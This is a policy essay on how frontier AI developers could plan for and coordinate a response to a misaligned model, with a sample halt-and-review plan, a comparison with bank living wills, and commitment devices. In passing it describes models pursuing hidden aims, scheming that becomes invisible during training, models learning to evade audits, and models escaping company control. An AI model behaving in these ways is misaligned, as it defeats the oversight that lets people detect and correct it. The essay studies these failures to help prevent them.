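If a developer writes its plan alone, others may not know how to respond when it issues a warning. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that current policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would respond to one together. Even very good prevention leaves a lot of risk. If five developers each had a 99% chance of avoiding a serious failure in any given year, the chance of at least one failure in ten years would be about 40%.

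Mengesha recommends three things that other dangerous fields already have. The last column gives examples of what each might look like in AI.

| Tool | Where it exists | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | International health rules require countries to report possible emergencies within a fixed time | Developers warn each other within three days of a failed alignment audit |
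| Shared protocols | The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents | A common scale that runs from a blocked attempt to misbehave to an escaped model |
| Standing venues | Each US infrastructure sector has a lead agency that brings its companies together through permanent channels | A body that already holds drills with developers, cloud companies and officials |

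Mengesha acknowledges that the comparisons have limits. Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks are easier to classify than a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself. The nuclear and health systems also developed over decades, partly by learning from disasters, which may not be possible with AI.

New venues may not always be necessary. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

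Mengesha's main proposal is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing their actions, the triggers for them and the resources set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, a developer might plan to move a dangerous model to a government facility that had made no plans to receive it. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing or government contracts, and companies that failed to act on their own triggers would lose a deposit.

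The case for the registry rests partly on experiments about climate change. Players who don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing to the effort to avoid it. They would all prefer to cooperate, but each expects the others to hold back. A registry can show each company what the others intend to do, though it can't reveal where the threshold for dangerous AI lies.

### A sample plan

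Suppose audits keep finding that a developer's new model pursues hidden aims, and two attempts to fix it fail. The developer's published plan for this case might look like this, with illustrative deadlines.

| Part | What the company does |
|---|---|
| First warning | Keeps the model away from customers and AI research as soon as one audit finds hidden aims |
| Trigger | Starts the full plan when an outside team has confirmed the finding and two fixes have failed. A fix fails if a new audit finds hidden aims, or finds none but nobody can explain why they disappeared |
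| Who decides | Lets either the head of safety or the lead outside evaluator start the plan. The chief executive can't cancel it |
| First day | Stops training the model and anything built from it. Shuts down every running copy and cancels its access to company systems. Locks the weights offline and saves all records. Starts checking code and training data that the model produced |
| Who is told | Tells the board, staff, evaluators and government safety officials on the first day, other frontier developers within three days, and the public within two weeks |
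| What continues | Keeps selling older models that pass a new audit. Lets safety researchers study the locked model in a sealed environment. Moves capabilities researchers to safety work on full pay for a year |
| Outside review | Gives three outside evaluators 60 days to report. If they are late, the halt continues |
| Restarting | Trains again only if the reviewers can explain the hidden aims, a new method removes them, the same method works on test models in which the reviewers secretly planted other aims, and a board committee agrees. Starts with a smaller model |
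| Closing | Ends frontier training for good if the reviewers haven't approved a restart within 12 months, or if a model trained with the new method fails in the same way. Spends what it can on safety research and publishes the results |

The rule about clean audits exists because audits sometimes miss hidden aims. If an audit detects hidden aims 60% of the time, a plan that requires three detections in a row would start only 22% of the time for a model that has them. Retraining could lower that figure further by teaching the model to hide its aims better.

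The reviewers would need to test saved versions of the model from different stages of training, as well as the finished one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing something else, can increase during training and then stop being visible. Reviewers should also check whether the training tasks reward harmful behaviour, and they could judge whether the company's methods are likely to work on its next, more capable models.

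Other developers need the warning because, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues, serious misalignment in one company's model is evidence that other companies' models may be misaligned too. The likely causes aren't specific to one company's training. A developer that received the warning should explain why it doesn't expect the same fault in its own models. To limit the antitrust risk, the company giving the warning would share only its findings, and each rival would decide for itself whether to stop.

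The rule for "anything built from it" resembles a definition in SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in September 2024. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. Without such a rule, a company could shut down the model but keep using a smaller one that had learned from it.

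The most contentious choice is to make no exception for competition. A rival might overtake the company within weeks, and the company might then argue, as Anthropic has, that the world is safer with a careful developer in front. That argument depends on the company's AI being safer than its rival's, and a company that has twice failed to remove hidden aims from its best model has lost much of its reason to believe that.

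The sample plan works only while the company still controls the model. If copies had escaped, locking up the weights wouldn't help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. A full contingency plan would need a section on the costly cases, with contacts at cloud companies and internet providers. For the impossible cases, the useful work has to happen beforehand, by reducing the number of systems an escaped AI could attack.

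### Would publishing it lower risk?

The case for publishing a plan is that people outside the company could use it too. A private plan might guide the company itself just as well on the first day.

Staff and regulators could hold the company to a published plan. An employee who objects to a risky training run today has to argue about the company's values. If the plan were public, they could point to a trigger in it that the company had ignored, and a journalist or regulator could check the claim.

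If a developer published its plan, rivals could match it before anyone needed it. Suppose, as in an earlier example, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if a developer continues, 20% if it stops alone and 5% if everyone follows. If there is a 20% chance that everyone follows, stopping raises the risk from 15% to 17%. If published plans raise that chance to 40%, stopping lowers the risk to 14%.

Outsiders could also find gaps early. The clearest evidence is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded 12 companies' published policies on many criteria, including whether each company would halt development if its controls weren't good enough. On that criterion, the best four scored only 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. The graders found that OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest danger level but didn't address withdrawing a model already in use,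 and that xAI promised only that it "may" shut a system down.

Finding a gap doesn't mean the company will close it. Anthropic was one of the four best, partly because it had committed to pause training. Two months later it replaced that commitment with one that depends on its rivals. Publication let critics compare the two versions and object, but it didn't prevent the change.

This is also the best example of the first objection to publishing, that **companies revise their promises under pressure**. A company could reduce the problem by promising 90 days' notice of any change that weakens the plan, and by barring changes once a warning has appeared. It could break that promise too, but the public would be able to see that it had.

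Promises are easy to make, especially about a situation that may never arise. A company could publish an impressive plan to please regulators and never train anyone to carry it out, which Mengesha calls performative compliance. The best response is to look for preparations that require money or effort, such as funds set aside for the review, a facility ready to hold the weights, or an unannounced drill in which the company has to shut down a real training run within a day.

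**Legal exposure** is a more practical worry. A plan for handling a model with hidden aims could become evidence that the company knew its product might have them. One reader on Redwood Research's blog suspected that companies discuss such plans only in whispers because the discussions could get leaders into trouble. Anthropic's extra exposure may be small, since its share prospectus already warns of existential risk. Antitrust law may be the greater danger. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit treated Amodei's essay as an offer to competitors, so a published promise to stop if rivals do could attract the same claim. A promise to stop based on the results of the company's own audits would be safer.

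Publishing every detail of the plan would create security risks. Knowing where a company stores its weights would help thieves, and a future model might learn from its training data which audits would get it shut down. *Total research transparency would be nice* favours extreme openness anyway, because it would make safety rules much easier to write and enforce. As a compromise, a company could publish the triggers, deadlines and decision-makers, but show the test questions and security arrangements only to evaluators and officials. Mengesha's registry would work in a similar way.

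The hardest objection to answer is that a plan may give **false reassurance**. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment fails, and a plan lowers the chance of catastrophe after a failure from 50% to 40%. The total risk falls from 10% to 8%. But if the plan makes the company bolder and the chance of failure rises to 25%, the total risk is back at 10%. Drills may also help here, because a drill that goes badly makes people less confident in the plan. An honest plan would list the failures it can't handle.

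### What happened to the banks' plans

Large banks have had to write plans for their own failure since the 2008 financial crisis. In the United States, these "living wills" describe how a bank could close without damaging the rest of the economy. The bank publishes a substantial part of the plan, and regulators can reject it.

There is some evidence that the plans changed how investors behaved. *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina, Liberty Street Economics, 2018) compares banks that had to write living wills with combinations of similar banks that didn't. Funding costs for the first group rose by about 0.22 percentage points, or roughly 10%. The increase was largest for the banks whose failure would have done the most damage. This suggests that investors charged more to lend because they had become less sure of a government rescue. But only the largest banks had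 to write plans, and they faced other new rules in the same years, so the living wills may not explain the whole increase.

Penalties more directly changed what banks could do. In December 2016, regulators found that Wells Fargo hadn't fixed the problems in its plan, and barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. Earlier that year, they had judged the plans of five large banks "not credible", according to Better Markets' *Living Wills Because the Banks Won't* (2016). Banks had been filing plans for years by then, so requiring them to write and partly publish their plans had evidently not been enough to make the plans good.

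The bank failures of 2023 tested the plans, with poor results. Swiss authorities had spent months preparing to restructure Credit Suisse, and the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concludes that they could have carried out the plan. They arranged a merger with UBS instead because they doubted that the plan would restore confidence. The preparation still had some value, because the Swiss regulator would have used the plan that same day if the merger talks had failed.

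The American banks that failed that spring had done less planning. Silicon Valley Bank held $209 billion in assets, and by then Congress had set the main threshold for requiring living wills at $250 billion. "What is damning is there appears to have been no playbook," the financial analyst Karen Petrou said in American Banker's *Dud-Frank?*. Better Markets' *The Banking Agencies Must Strengthen Resolution Planning* (2023) goes further and claims that up-to-date, workable plans would have prevented the failures. That is hard to believe of Silicon Valley Bank. Gruenberg's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Regional Bank Failures of 2023* (2024) reports that the bank was losing money on its investments and lost nearly 30% of its deposits within hours.

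Planning can also commit people to the wrong response. Travis Hill, as acting chairman of the US agency that insures bank deposits, criticised a planning rule that strongly favoured moving a failed bank into a temporary "bridge bank". In 2023, customers kept withdrawing money from bridge banks, which lost value as a result.

The banks' experience is a reason for AI developers to write plans with several options and rehearse them at realistic speed. It gives much less support to publication alone, because the plans that changed banks' behaviour were compulsory and came with penalties. The comparison is also imperfect, and the AI case looks harder, because banks had failed many times before and regulators knew roughly what they were planning for.

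### Making a plan harder to abandon

A company that publishes a plan can limit its own freedom to drop it, or a government can do so.

| Device | How it holds the company to the plan | How the company might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger | Evaluators decide when the plan starts | Restrict what they can see, or replace them |
| Board or trust control | People with no financial stake must approve any restart | Change the plan or the people |
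| Escrowed money | An independent holder gives the money to safety research if the company breaks the plan | Accept the loss |
| Contracts | A cloud company must cut off frontier training when the plan starts | Persuade the cloud company not to enforce the contract |
| Law | A regulator can impose fines or order a shutdown | Lobby for a weaker law |
| Locked chips | Chips block forbidden training for a fixed time | Use other chips |

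Outside triggers guard against self-deception at the moment when a company is most prone to it. They would fit existing arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both let outside evaluators work inside the company but haven't given them the power to order a halt. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be better suited to approving a restart than to ordering a halt, because the trustees could deliberate safely while the halt remained in place.

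An escrow would have to be very large to work as a penalty. If a halt would cost a company $20 billion and the company had a 50% chance of getting away with breaking its plan, breaking it would save money on average unless the company stood to lose more than $40 billion from the escrow. A smaller fund could still be useful to pay for the halt. It could cover the outside review, the researchers' salaries and the minimum payments the company owes for computing, so that the board could afford to follow the plan.

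Contracts can involve parties with their own reasons to enforce them, but the obvious partners have conflicts of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to AI developers and own shares in them. An insurer might be stricter, because it would have to pay if the developer ignored a warning.

Only a law could bind every developer in a country, including those that would never volunteer. SB 1047 would have required developers to be capable of a full shutdown and to describe when they would carry one out. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents. But The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that "reporting is not response", and that the US government has no plan for a system that crosses a dangerous threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February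 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A law modelled on living wills could require developers to file contingency plans. It could also let a regulator reject weak plans and restrict a company's training until it improved them.

The strongest commitment device doesn't exist yet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that an owner could commit to a set of rules for a fixed period. Even the owner couldn't undo the commitment, and rivals could verify it. Companies could promise to renew well before the period ended, so that the others would have some warning if one failed to renew.

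A commitment that nobody can undo is also dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such commitments can leave people with no way out when the stakes are high, and can make extortion easier. If a company had locked its chips and another developer's AI then began attacking hospitals, the company might need those chips to train a defence. Someone would need the power to release the lock in an emergency, and a company that wanted to abandon its plan would try to convince that person that the emergency had come.
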